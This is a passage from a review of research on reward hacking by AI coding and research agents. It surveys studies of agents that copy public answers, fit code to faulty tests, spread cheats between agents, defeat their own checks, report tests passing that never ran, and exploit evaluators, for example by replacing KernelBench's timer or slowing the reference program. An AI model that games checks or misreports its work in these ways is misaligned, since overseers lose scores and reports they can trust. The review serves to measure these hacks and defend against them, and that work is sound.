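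### Do more capable models exploit more?

In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, found the opposite pattern with AgentPressureBench, a benchmark of 34 machine-learning tasks adapted from Kaggle competitions. For each task, the agent's files include a public test set with the answers, while a private test set stays hidden. After every round, a simulated user reports the public score and demands a better one, for up to 30 rounds.

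Thirteen models attempted each task three times, for a total of 1,326 runs. A judge model read the code and flagged a run if the agent had used the public answers as a shortcut in any round. It flagged 403 runs, or 30%, including at least one on every task. In about half of the flagged rounds, the agent copied the answers directly into its predictions, and in nearly half it trained on them.

Chen, Lau and colleagues found that models with higher private scores tended to exploit the answers more often. The rank correlation was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after all 30, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only 13 models from four families, the effect of ability is hard to separate from differences between developers. The GPT models exploited the answers in 61% of runs and the Claude models in 27%, while the older Llama models almost never did. GPT-5.4 did so in 97% of its runs, although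 its private scores were middling. Many GPT runs ended soon after the agent reached a perfect public score by copying the answers, which left little time for legitimate improvement.

Both results can be right, because the benchmarks count different things. Better models may leave fewer accidental gaps but find more loopholes. A gap in SpecBench usually means the agent failed to build a coherent program, and weaker models fail at this more often. To exploit the answers in AgentPressureBench, an agent has to notice that they are available and write code that uses them, which stronger models do more readily.

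The user's tone also mattered in a small test of 12 runs per setting. By round five, 25% of runs had exploited the answers when the user was gentle, 75% when the user was insistent, and 42% when the user was abusive.

The standard instructions did not forbid using the public answers, so an agent might have thought this was allowed, and an explicit ban removed most of the exploitation. But in one run, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the labels into its submission even though it had been told to treat them as a held-out test and had decided not to train on them. Its public score was a perfect 1.00 and its private score was 0.01.

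### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Research agents increasingly read each other's code and scores, as the nine agents at Anthropic did, so a hack that one agent discovers can become an example for the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code for specific tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

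Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents with no examples to read, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence in their instructions and 4 of 68 without it.

When the shared record contained a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the rate from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated.

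Vaid offers two explanations, and the results support both. The label seems to work as permission, since changing only the label changes the rate of cheating. A cheat also gives the agent code that passes the test, even if that cheat was rejected. That code is especially useful here because no honest solution can pass, so cheating may be less common in tasks where honest work also earns a good score.

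The same effect could occur in a loop with only one agent. When the record presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. A harness that puts earlier high-scoring attempts into each prompt provides this kind of record. The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if it had not.

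Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents and let every agent see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

How agents respond to cheats also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, was among the most susceptible to picking up hacks from other models' code. They trained small open models in a way that led those models to cheat on coding tasks, then gave the resulting passing code to other models as reference material. With ten such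 references, Claude Opus 4.7 produced hacks in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. The hack in this experiment was an extra settings file that made failed tests report success. Hu and colleagues caution that a model with a low rate may have refused to cheat, but may also have failed to recognize the trick or been unable to reproduce it.

They also passed code along chains of agents, so that only the first agent saw work from the original cheater. Some hacks persisted on hard tasks, where honest solutions were scarce. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a hack that ended the test program early with a success signal became more common along the chain, and the code contained more frequent and more persuasive justifications for it. An agent further down the chain could therefore mistake the hack for good engineering.

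### How definitions change the rates

Published rates of reward hacking range from a few percent to about 75 percent, in large part because studies count different things.

| Source | What counts as a hack | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, kernels | A public gain without a private gain | 73.8% of optimizations |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, algorithms | A public gain without a private gain | 46.8% of optimizations |
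| Chen, Lau and colleagues | Use of the public answers in at least one round | 30.4% of runs |
| Vaid, agents working alone | Code fitted to the faulty test against the rules | 7% of agents |
| Chen, Wen and Kirchner | Cheating confirmed in the agent's record | 2.4% of methods |

The first two rates compare scores, so nobody has to judge what the agent was trying to do. But they also count bad luck and honest overfitting, and they miss any hack that also inflates the private score, as some of the shortcuts in the weak-to-strong study did. The other three are based on the agent's behaviour. They can catch a hack that gained nothing, but they depend on the rules of the task and on the judge. When Chen, Lau and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers on 214 rounds, it missed 15 cases of exploitation and wrongly flagged 2, so their 30.4% is probably too low.

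The rates also depend on what each study counts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner counted individual methods, whereas AgentPressureBench counts a whole run of up to 30 rounds as exploitative if any round is. If every method had an independent 2.4% chance of cheating, 52% of runs with 30 methods would contain at least one cheat. Counted that way, the study with the lowest rate in the table would have a higher rate than AgentPressureBench.

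Hu and colleagues combined both approaches. A submission counted as a hack only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the ordinary tests, and failed a stricter evaluation that ran the code directly. This avoids most false alarms. But the stricter evaluation used the same test cases, so a program that had memorized the answers would pass it and not count as a hack. Vaid's definition covers memorized answers, so the two experiments on spreading largely measured different kinds of cheating. That may partly explain why the models rank so differently in the two experiments.

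Comparisons between agents are therefore safest when the definition of hacking and the tasks are the same. Srikanth and colleagues measured hacking by AIDE²'s agents on kernel tasks by comparing public and private gains, so their rates should be compared with the 73.8% in the table, not the 2.4%.

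## Whether self-rewriting makes agents cheat more or less

An outer loop keeps the rewrite with the highest score, so it might produce agents that are better and better at inflating scores. Zhang and colleagues warned of this in their paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine. If a benchmark leaves out something people care about, such as safety, they wrote, the loop could make the problem worse with every generation. But selecting on a private score could instead reduce cheating, because the loop would drop agents that inflate their public scores with worthless solutions and keep those whose gains carry over.

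Each prediction holds for some rewrites:

| Effect of the rewrite | Public score | Private score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds better solutions | Rises | Rises |
| The agent submits hacks in place of honest solutions | Rises | Falls |
| The agent adds hacks that cost it nothing | Rises | Unchanged |
| The agent finds hacks that fool both scores | Rises | Rises |

A loop that selects on the public score accepts all of these hacks. If it selects on the private score instead, it rejects hacks that replace honest work but rewards those that inflate both scores. It neither favors nor rejects hacks that leave the private score unchanged, so they can get in by luck or alongside a useful edit.

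### Hacking rates in the AIDE² run

To see how the run had changed its agents' behaviour, Srikanth and colleagues tested them on kernel tasks from KernelBench, a kind of work that the selection benchmark did not include. As in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the agent saw only how fast the kernel ran in isolation, and the researchers then measured the kernel's effect on training a whole network, here the language model GPT-2 or one of two image networks. They scored 38 kernel-network pairs. Every agent used Gemini 3 Flash and had 20 steps per run, and the speeds are averages over three runs.

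A pair counted as hacked if the kernel was more than 2% faster than the original in isolation, but crashed during training or kept less than half of its speedup there. For example, a kernel that was 40% faster in isolation would count as hacked if it was less than 20% faster in training.

| Agent | Rate | Hacked pairs out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀, the starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| AIDE₄₇, halfway | 39% | 15 |
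| AIDE₈₅, the final agent | 32% | 12 |
| Human-built agent | 39% | 15 |

If the pairs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between 21 and 12 about 6% of the time, so the fall is suggestive but not conclusive. The true uncertainty may be larger, because a bad kernel paired with several networks can add several hacks at once. It could also be smaller, because all the agents faced the same pairs. If nine pairs went from hacked to clean and none went the other way, chance would produce a split that uneven about 0.4% of the time. If 15 pairs went from hacked to clean and six went the other way, the probability would be about 8%.

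AIDE₈₅ beat the agent Weco's engineers built by three pairs, but the standard error of that difference is about four, so there is no good evidence that it hacks less.

Weco's first report, in July 2026, gave somewhat higher rates. *AIDE²: The First Real Evidence of Self-Improving AI*, by the software firm Noqta (2026), lists them as 63% for the starting agent, 34% for AIDE₈₅ and 42% for the human-built agent, which would be 24, 13 and 16 out of 38 pairs. The overall pattern is the same, but the starting agent's count changed by three pairs between the two reports, as much as the gap between AIDE₈₅ and the human-built agent.

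An agent could also have a lower hacking rate because it fails more often. A kernel that is no faster than the original can't count as hacked, so an agent that failed at every task would have a rate of zero. AIDE₈₅'s results on other benchmarks make this explanation unlikely, but counting the kernels that really sped up training would be a better test. The runs were also short, and *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* found more hacking in longer searches, so the agents might compare differently after 100 steps.

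### The defences in the evolved code

Noqta credits the loop with building a three-layer defence against reward hacking that nobody had asked for. Srikanth and colleagues write only that some of the new mechanisms may account for the lower rate. Some of the mechanisms could have contributed much more than others.

The most plausible cause is a fixed instruction in every prompt AIDE₈₅ uses for writing code. It says that a hidden test will determine the score and that the model should prefer robust solutions that generalize. A single sentence had a large effect on cheating in Vaid's experiments, but a model can also fail to follow an instruction. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), which also deals with agents that write kernels, uses similar prompts only as guidance and relies on separate checks of the code to enforce its rules. AIDE₈₅'s instruction might also have less effect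 if the model had evidence that there was no hidden test.

Another addition prompts the model to try again if its code is shorter than 40 characters, which catches stubs and placeholders. This can hardly explain the result on kernels, because any kernel that runs, legitimate or not, is much longer.

The last is a penalty meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that got one lucky high score. It lowers each candidate's score according to its distance from the median of the top candidates. Suppose the penalty is a fraction λ of that distance. A candidate with score *s* above the median *m* then gets:

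s − λ(s − m) = (1 − λ)s + λm

As long as λ is less than 1, the adjusted score still rises with *s*, so the highest score stays the highest. With λ at 0.5, scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.78 become 0.875, 0.80 and 0.77, in the same order. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs, they found it had never changed which candidate the agent selected. Noqta's description of it as "statistical outlier removal" is wrong, because it removed nothing. People reading evolved code can easily credit it with an effect it never had, as happened here.

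Changes unrelated to cheating could also have lowered the rate. With AIDE₀'s long prompts, a successful hack became an example for all later steps, which is less likely with AIDE₈₅'s short prompts. The human-built agent, whose prompts were also shorter, had the same rate as AIDE₄₇, which fits this explanation but is far from proof. The new search policy keeps several approaches going, so a hack is less likely to take over the whole search, although forking can carry a hack from one approach to another.

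The SpecBench experiments also show that the search rule can affect hacking even when the model stays the same. Zhao and colleagues combined several coding agents with different search rules. Autoresearch produced the largest gap between visible and hidden test scores with Codex, while AIDE's tree search produced the largest gap with OpenCode. A rewrite that reduces hacking in one set-up may therefore increase it in another.

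Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their rates which rewrites caused the fall. Adding the instruction to AIDE₀, or removing it from AIDE₈₅, would be an easy way to test the most likely cause.

It is also unclear whether selection on the private score was responsible, as Noqta claims. Researchers could test this by running the same outer loop with selection on the public score and comparing the two sets of agents on kernels. The two loops could easily select different agents, since rewrites often ranked differently on the two scores. Testing the final agents from the other two AIDE² runs would also help, because the agent in a single run could have gained a helpful instruction by luck.

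### Repairing an evaluation

One task in the AIDE² run had a faulty script for computing the private score. If a solution failed a single test case, the script crashed on all of them. AIDE₈₅ contains a small patch for this. The agent that wrote the patch described it as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode". Srikanth and colleagues find it interesting that AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it.

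The repair is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it sounds. The fault lowered scores, so an agent optimizing only for its score would have made the same repair. For example, if a solution passes 19 of 20 cases, the faulty script gives it 0 and the repaired one might give it 0.95.

The patch also makes versions harder to compare. Agents without it still lost points to the crash, so part of a later agent's higher grade may come from the repair rather than from better research. On a benchmark of 20 tasks, an extra 0.2 on one task would raise the grade by 0.01, about as much as the average accepted rewrite did. The four held-out benchmarks don't have this problem.

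More worryingly, the agent's code could affect how the private score was computed. In this case the change made the score more accurate, but the loop would also have accepted a change that inflated it.

Amazon researchers reported a more impressive correction in *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026). They had agents improve the training of a 30-billion-parameter language model for a public competition in solving logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, seven agents tried different training data and settings, while an eighth reran the baseline to measure noise. A "meta agent" then read the results and wrote the search policy for the next round. No human was involved until the final submission.

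| Round | Internal score | Competition leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents raised the internal score to a record, mostly by improving on equation puzzles, where the model had looked weakest. Its score on those puzzles rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard result hardly changed. When the agents gave the equation puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell without hurting the leaderboard result. The meta agent concluded that the internal score had become misleading, and for the fourth round it asked for changes that might lower that score while improving the leaderboard result, such as a more even mix of puzzles. The final model came 8th of roughly 4,000 entries, scoring 0.86 to the leader's 0.87.

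The survey by Chen and colleagues describes this as an autonomous system "noticing and correcting the corruption of its own improvement signal". That is fair, but the meta agent worked under rules that people had written and that it could not edit. These rules made the leaderboard authoritative and required the agent to treat the gap between the two scores as a warning sign. The agent still had to work out what had gone wrong and what to try next. There is little evidence that the correction helped, since the leaderboard score rose by only 0.01 afterwards, in a single campaign. The loop had also used the leaderboard as a guide throughout, so even 0.86 may be slightly too high.

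### A version that defeated its check

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a clear example of a loop that rewarded cheating. Its coding agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests and that they had passed, when it had not run them. This tended to happen when its context was very long. Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 150 iterations to see whether it could fix the problem.

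Each version attempted three programming tasks. It could earn one point per task for making no false report and, if it earned that point, a second for using tools in every call to the model. An automatic check looked for signs that the model had imitated a tool's output. Version 96 reduced the false reports and averaged 1.67 points per task, or five of the six possible points. Version 114 averaged a perfect 2.0 by defeating the check, without solving the problem of false reports.

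Selection made the gaming worse, because higher-scoring versions in this system are more likely to become parents. There was no private score on which version 114 would have done badly, and the agents could edit code that the check depended on. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they found that this reduced gaming but did not prevent it.

### Cheating that gained nothing

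*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent 12 or 24 hours to build another agent that solves problems in areas such as mathematics, science or software repair. The coding agent can test the new agent on a development set any number of times. A separate container holds the answers, and the final test set stays locked until development is over. As in self-rewriting, an agent repeatedly edits an agent to raise a score, though this isn't a full self-rewriting loop.

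Lu and colleagues ran 39 combinations of model and subject three times each. An auditing agent flagged five of the 117 runs for cheating, but none of the five had inflated its test score. In three of them, all by GPT-5.3-Codex, the finished agent scored lower than in either of that model's other runs on the same subject. A flagged run by Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than that model's other two, so agents that try to cheat do not always do worse honest work.

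While Lu and colleagues were developing the benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex found a flaw that gave it the answers to all 591 development questions in the science task. The answers didn't help on the test set, which had different questions, but a loop that selected on the development score would have recorded a large improvement.

Cheating was much more common when the agents had no honest way to succeed. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues withheld the access key that the finished agent needed to call its model, and the agents broke the rules in seven of eight runs. The models had almost always refused when told directly to look for ways to exploit the evaluation. The auditor agreed with a human on all eight runs without a key, but only one of those runs involved no cheating, so this is a weak test of whether the auditor raises false alarms.

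### Agents that write their own tests

A self-improving agent can also be misled by its own tests without trying to cheat. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had language models write programs to play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model could edit both its program and the tests used to judge it. A hidden evaluation measured how well the final program played.

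Across seven models and five games, all 35 programs scored at least 0.70 on their own tests, but 15 played worse than random. GPT-5.5's programs got a perfect 1.00 on their own tests in every game, but its Seaquest program scored no points in the hidden evaluation, where random play averages 68.

Some programs never learned to play, while others learned and then got worse but kept passing their own tests, which changed along with them. In one Breakout run, the score on the hidden evaluation rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the program passed nearly all its own tests throughout. This can happen when an agent tests only easy situations or makes the same mistaken assumption in the program and the tests. The hidden evaluation also changed how the games responded to the controls. The models could not observe this change, so even careful tests might have missed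 some failures.

Guo and colleagues give a general limit on what such tests can do. Let α be the chance that a rule rejects a change that does no harm, and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. If the rule uses only evidence that the agent can see, then:

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

TV measures how different that evidence looks in the two cases, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, so at least one of them is 40% or more. The limit shows that self-written tests fail when good and bad changes look alike to the agent, not that such tests are always bad.

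Stricter rules for the tests did not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues tried accepting only edits that made the tests stronger, and also tried requiring the program to beat a trivial baseline. With either rule, four of six models ended up with worse Breakout programs than with no rule. The models did better when a hidden audit compared each new program with the current one, restored the old one after a clear decline, and told the model only whether the change was accepted. Gemini 3 Flash's average score rose from 7.9 to 30.0. Revealing the audit's scores never helped and lowered the average for five of the six models, although some of those differences are probably noise because each setting had three runs.

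But much of the hidden audit's benefit may come from being able to undo a bad change. When Guo and colleagues gave each method the same number of attempts, the average over four models was 7.7 points with no protection and 15.4 with the hidden audit. A rule that also restored old versions, but relied on the model's own tests, reached 13.9, only 1.5 points below the hidden audit.

### What separates the cases

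The most important difference is whether an agent can raise the score that counts without doing better work. Version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine could do this because it could edit code that the check relied on, and the Atari agents could because they wrote their own tests. The agents in the Meta-Agent Challenge could not reach the test set. Keeping scores secret helps, but it seems to matter less than keeping them out of the agent's control. Amazon's meta agent saw the leaderboard after every round but used it to correct a mistake. Version 114 defeated a check it could not read. AIDE² falls in between, because it hid the private data from the working agent but left one scoring script that could be patched.

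Whether an agent can still make honest gains also matters. When Lu and colleagues took away the means of succeeding honestly, cheating rose from 5 in 117 runs to 7 in 8. AIDE₈₅ had 20 steps on kernels it had never worked on before, so it probably still had honest improvements to find. An agent that had been optimizing the same kernels for weeks might behave differently.

These comparisons are rough because the studies used different models and tasks and counted different things as cheating. None ran the same self-rewriting loop with and without a private score and measured how often the resulting agents cheated.

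A private score also doesn't protect against hacks that raise both scores, like some of the shortcuts in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study. The kernel measurement counts a gain as hacked only if the gain shrinks or the kernel crashes in training, so it could not detect such a hack in AIDE₈₅.

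## Which defences work, and how well

Developers can defend an experiment loop against reward hacking before the run, while the agent works, when the loop chooses between results, and after the run. Researchers have measured how well some defences work at each of these points, though rarely on the same tasks.

### Keeping answers and scoring code out of reach

Hiding the answers takes little effort, but they often remain available in places developers don't expect. When the developer Poolside tested its coding models, it found that all four of its agentic benchmarks could be hacked to some degree. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), an agent could look up a reference solution on the web or find it in old versions of the code that were still in the task files. Poolside deleted the old versions and used the corrected files for all its reported scores.

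Hiding the answers is also not enough if the evaluator reports exact scores. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues removed every label from the agents' machines, but the agents still recovered some labels from the scoring service.

An evaluator can also accept work it should reject. KernelBench times each kernel with an ordinary Python function, and a submission can replace that function with one that always returns zero. The evaluator then reports an infinite speedup, whatever the kernel does.

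In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them and without seeing the evaluators' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Many of these tasks had several separate loopholes, so fixing one would have left others open. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. It could pass by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process, or by replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected text.

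### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues therefore built a loop that repeatedly attacks and repairs an evaluator. It uses three agents:

1. The hacker tries to get full marks without doing the task. If it fails three times in a row, the loop stops.
2. The fixer reads the successful attack and edits the evaluator to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If its solution fails, the loop undoes the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.

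Without a solver, the fixer could stop every attack by rejecting everything.

The hacker can read the evaluator's code, but the agents that the evaluator will later judge cannot. This access lets a weak model find attacks that a stronger one might find later. KernelBench computes speedup by dividing a reference program's running time by the submitted kernel's. One hacker searched the computer's memory for the reference program and slowed it down, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attackers without the code had thought of this.

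Fixers working on different tasks also share their repairs. The final evaluator for the first KernelBench task used repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash, then tested the repaired evaluator against attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 133 of the attacks, they told Gemini 3.1 Pro to use one of 15 exploits that other teams had published. In another 49, it had to find its own. The table shows the share of submissions that passed.

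| Evaluator | Published exploits | The model's own attacks | Honest kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Final output of the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, after relaxing two rules | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Hacker could not read the code, no shared repairs | 52% | 20% | 98% |
| Hacker could not read the code, shared repairs | 6% | 0% | 98% |
| Hacker could read the code, no shared repairs | 2% | 0% | 98% |

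The second row shows what can happen without a proper solver. To save money, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver on KernelBench with a fixed reference solution. This solution never used the standard method for loading custom kernels, so it kept passing after the fixer blocked that method, while every honest kernel failed. They then showed the fixer these failures and asked it to relax the rules that caused them.

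A broken evaluator can look secure if it is judged only by its attack rate. After five rounds, the unrelaxed evaluator accepted only 5% of the published exploits, but it also rejected every honest kernel. Once relaxed, it accepted 98% of the honest kernels and 41% of the exploits. The relaxed evaluator blocked all the attacks only from the eighth round onward.

The fall from 62% to 0% is a strong result against known exploits. It is weaker evidence about new ones, because Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the evaluator, so the attackers could not adapt to the repairs. The loop's own hacker, which could adapt, was still finding new exploits when the run ended.

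The loop did less well on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line jobs. Published exploits passed 39% of the time, down from 50%, and the model's own attacks passed 17% of the time, down from 39%. Here the loop used a real solver, but the pass rate for honest attempts fell from 76% to 65%. One repaired evaluator compared a program's calculations with a reference, which stopped fakes but also rejected valid solutions that used a different formula. Some tasks can't be repaired. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, which leaves the same traces in the test container as simply deleting it.

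KernelBench is easier to harden because all its tasks share one evaluator, so a single repair protects all of them. A company that runs many experiments through the same scoring code could save effort in the same way. If every task has its own evaluator, the work of hardening grows with the number of tasks.

### Telling the agent not to cheat

An instruction adds almost no overhead to a run. In several of the studies described earlier, a sentence that banned cheating or hinted that it was allowed changed the hacking rate a great deal. But agents can ignore instructions. *PostTrainBench* (2026) has agents train a small language model for a particular benchmark and forbids training on the test data, but some agents did so anyway.

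An instruction not to cheat is also unclear if the rules don't define cheating. Most agents can recognize that copying an answer key is cheating, but they may not be able to tell whether they are allowed to choose the best of several training runs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) is designed to separate these cases by comparing a general request not to hack with clues about the specific hack to avoid. Small monitoring programs record whether the agent found a hidden solution or read the tests, so nobody has to judge its intentions. Developers could use such programs in real runs, but only for loopholes they had foreseen.

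### Asking the agent to check itself

Zhao and colleagues tested self-critique in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*. At certain steps, the model reviewed the history of the search, including the code changes and scores, and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If the answer was yes, later prompts included a warning. The loop still chose solutions by their public score. The table shows how often a public gain came without a private gain, averaged over three models.

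| When the agent reviewed its work | Kernels | Contest algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps reduced hacking on kernels by 17 points, and reviewing every new best score reduced it by 19. Reviewing 10% or 20% of steps did not help, and there is no obvious reason why 15% should, so a developer could hardly have picked the right setting in advance. Reviewing every new best score had the worst result on algorithms, where hacking rose by 21 points. The algorithm figures come from only ten problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but a rise that large is harder to dismiss.

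Self-critique may have failed on the algorithms because their code often showed no sign of the problem. A kernel that skips part of a calculation contains visible evidence of the trick, but a contest program that happens to suit a few public test cases can look like any other good program. The model can't tell from the code that the program's score is partly luck.

### Limiting submissions

A cap on submissions limits how much an agent can learn from the evaluator. In the weak-to-strong study, only extremely strict caps suppressed the agents' hacks. With any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and still used the same hacks.

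Moderate caps on submissions give little protection. An agent that changes one answer at a time can recover five labels in only six submissions, including one for the starting score. Caps also have a weak effect on the false gain from picking lucky runs, because that gain grows slowly with the number of tries. Cutting submissions from 100 to ten removes less than half of it.

Strict caps on submissions remove most of the feedback that makes experiment loops useful. A developer could instead allow many submissions to a public evaluator and very few to a private one, as is usual with private scores.

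### Choosing by a private score

Srikanth and colleagues reported that about a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected on the private score had beaten the incumbent on the public score. These rejections can't all be counted as prevented hacks, because some of the rewrites probably had lucky public scores and others may have been real improvements with unlucky private scores. A private score also becomes less reliable as a loop keeps selecting by it.

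Held-out tests can also detect hacking. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared them with a judge model. It gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, along with test files that the agents could read and edit, and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. A solution that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one counted as suspicious.

This check flagged 14 solutions across three agents. On inspection, seven were hacks, three were shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem, and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The check also missed about half of the hacks. Some agents had hard-coded answers but still failed the visible tests, which a solution must pass to be flagged. In three other cases, a shortcut passed every test, including the hidden ones.

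The judge model, GPT-5, saw only the problem and the final program. On problems with clear rules, it raised one false alarm and missed no known hack, and held-out tests added very little. But the two agents in this comparison produced only about four hacks on those problems, far too few to establish a low miss rate. Gabor and colleagues reviewed only suspicious solutions and a sample of the rest. They also warn that judges do worse on larger programs.

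Private scores can still help, most of all when they measure what the developer wants in a different way from the public score. In EVILGENIE, the hidden tests were drawn at random from the same pool as the visible ones, so a shortcut that passed the visible tests often passed the hidden ones too. For the kernels, the private score came from using the same code to train a whole network, a more realistic test that exposed many false gains.

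### Finding one command among hundreds

After the run, a person or a model can read the transcript, the record of everything the agent did. HackBench, Li and colleagues' set of 169 hacked runs, tests how well models do this. The model has to list the commands responsible for the hack. The median transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack.

Li and colleagues scored the lists by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged commands that really belong to a hack, and recall is the share of the hack's commands that the reviewer flagged. The F1 score combines them:

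F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose command 140 of 264 is the hack. A reviewer that flags commands 140 and 200 has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, so its F1 is 67%. Checking the false alarm takes someone a few minutes. A reviewer that flags only command 200 lets the hack through and scores zero on all three measures.

The best of eight models, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 of 64.9%, with a precision of 69.7% and a recall of 72.6%. It missed more than a quarter of the hacked commands in an average transcript. Six of the other seven models had an average F1 below 53%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the second-highest recall, at 68.6%, but nearly half of the commands it flagged were innocent.

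HackBench may be too hard in one way, because naming the exact command is harder than noticing that a run contains a hack, and noticing may be enough to disqualify a result. It may be too easy in other ways. Li and colleagues screened transcripts for natural hacks with GPT-5.6 Sol before people checked them, so hacks that this model could not recognize are probably missing. A model also wrote the inserted hacks.

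HackBench also doesn't show how often a reviewer would accuse an honest agent, because every transcript in it contains a hack. False accusations matter a lot when hacks are rare. Gabor and colleagues cite a study by METR in which GPT-5 hacked in 18 of 789 runs. METR's monitoring missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, a reviewer of the 789 runs would catch 15 hacks and raise about 35 false alarms, so only 30% of the alarms would be correct. If 30% of the runs contained hacks, as METR found for an older model on one benchmark, 89% of the same reviewer's alarms would be correct. A developer who reduces hacking should therefore expect a larger share of the remaining alarms to be false.

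### New datasets

A method that exploits the quirks of one dataset should fail on another, unless the new dataset shares those quirks. Some shortcuts in the weak-to-strong study passed their separate test sets because those sets had the same quirks.

Wen and colleagues recommend using several subjects during the search and testing the results on entirely new datasets. For instance, choosing the most common answer to a mathematics problem would not help predict which chat reply people prefer, because there is no single correct answer to count. But failure on a new subject doesn't prove that a method was a hack, since one of the legitimate methods from the chat task also failed on code.

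### Auditing the results

PostTrainBench shows why a leaderboard may need auditing even if it has an automated judge. The judge, an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex, reads the code from a run and checks whether the agent being tested trained on benchmark data and whether it trained only the assigned model. Li and colleagues report that the PostTrainBench team later re-audited its leaderboard and found that agents had built training data around held-out test items, copied the behaviour of outside models through paid services, and submitted models that other developers had already trained to follow instructions.

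The judge's questions directly cover swapping in a different model, but not learning from an outside model. Training data built around test items is a borderline case, because the rules allow similar datasets that don't overlap with the benchmark. A judge can apply its instructions correctly and still miss a hack that whoever wrote them did not foresee. Poolside also ran a judge, then reviewed its results by hand and found no significant hacking, but the company had built the judge to look for specific tricks it already knew about.

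Expert audits cost too much to cover every run. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), a similar benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, averages three runs per task but reports audits for only one of them. If the audit finds a serious violation, the score for that run drops to the starting model's score, *B*. Let *H* be the score from honest work and *C* the score from cheating. Cheating still gives a higher score on average if the chance *q* of being caught is low enough:

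q < (C − H) / (C − B)

Suppose the starting model scores 20, honest work scores 40 and cheating scores 70, and a run caught cheating is given the starting model's score. Cheating then scores higher on average than honest work unless the audit catches at least 60% of cheats. If an audit covered one run in three at random and caught every cheat in those runs, cheating would still average 53. A loop that selects by average score would favour the cheating version even if the agent hadn't worked this out.

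### Defences that fail together

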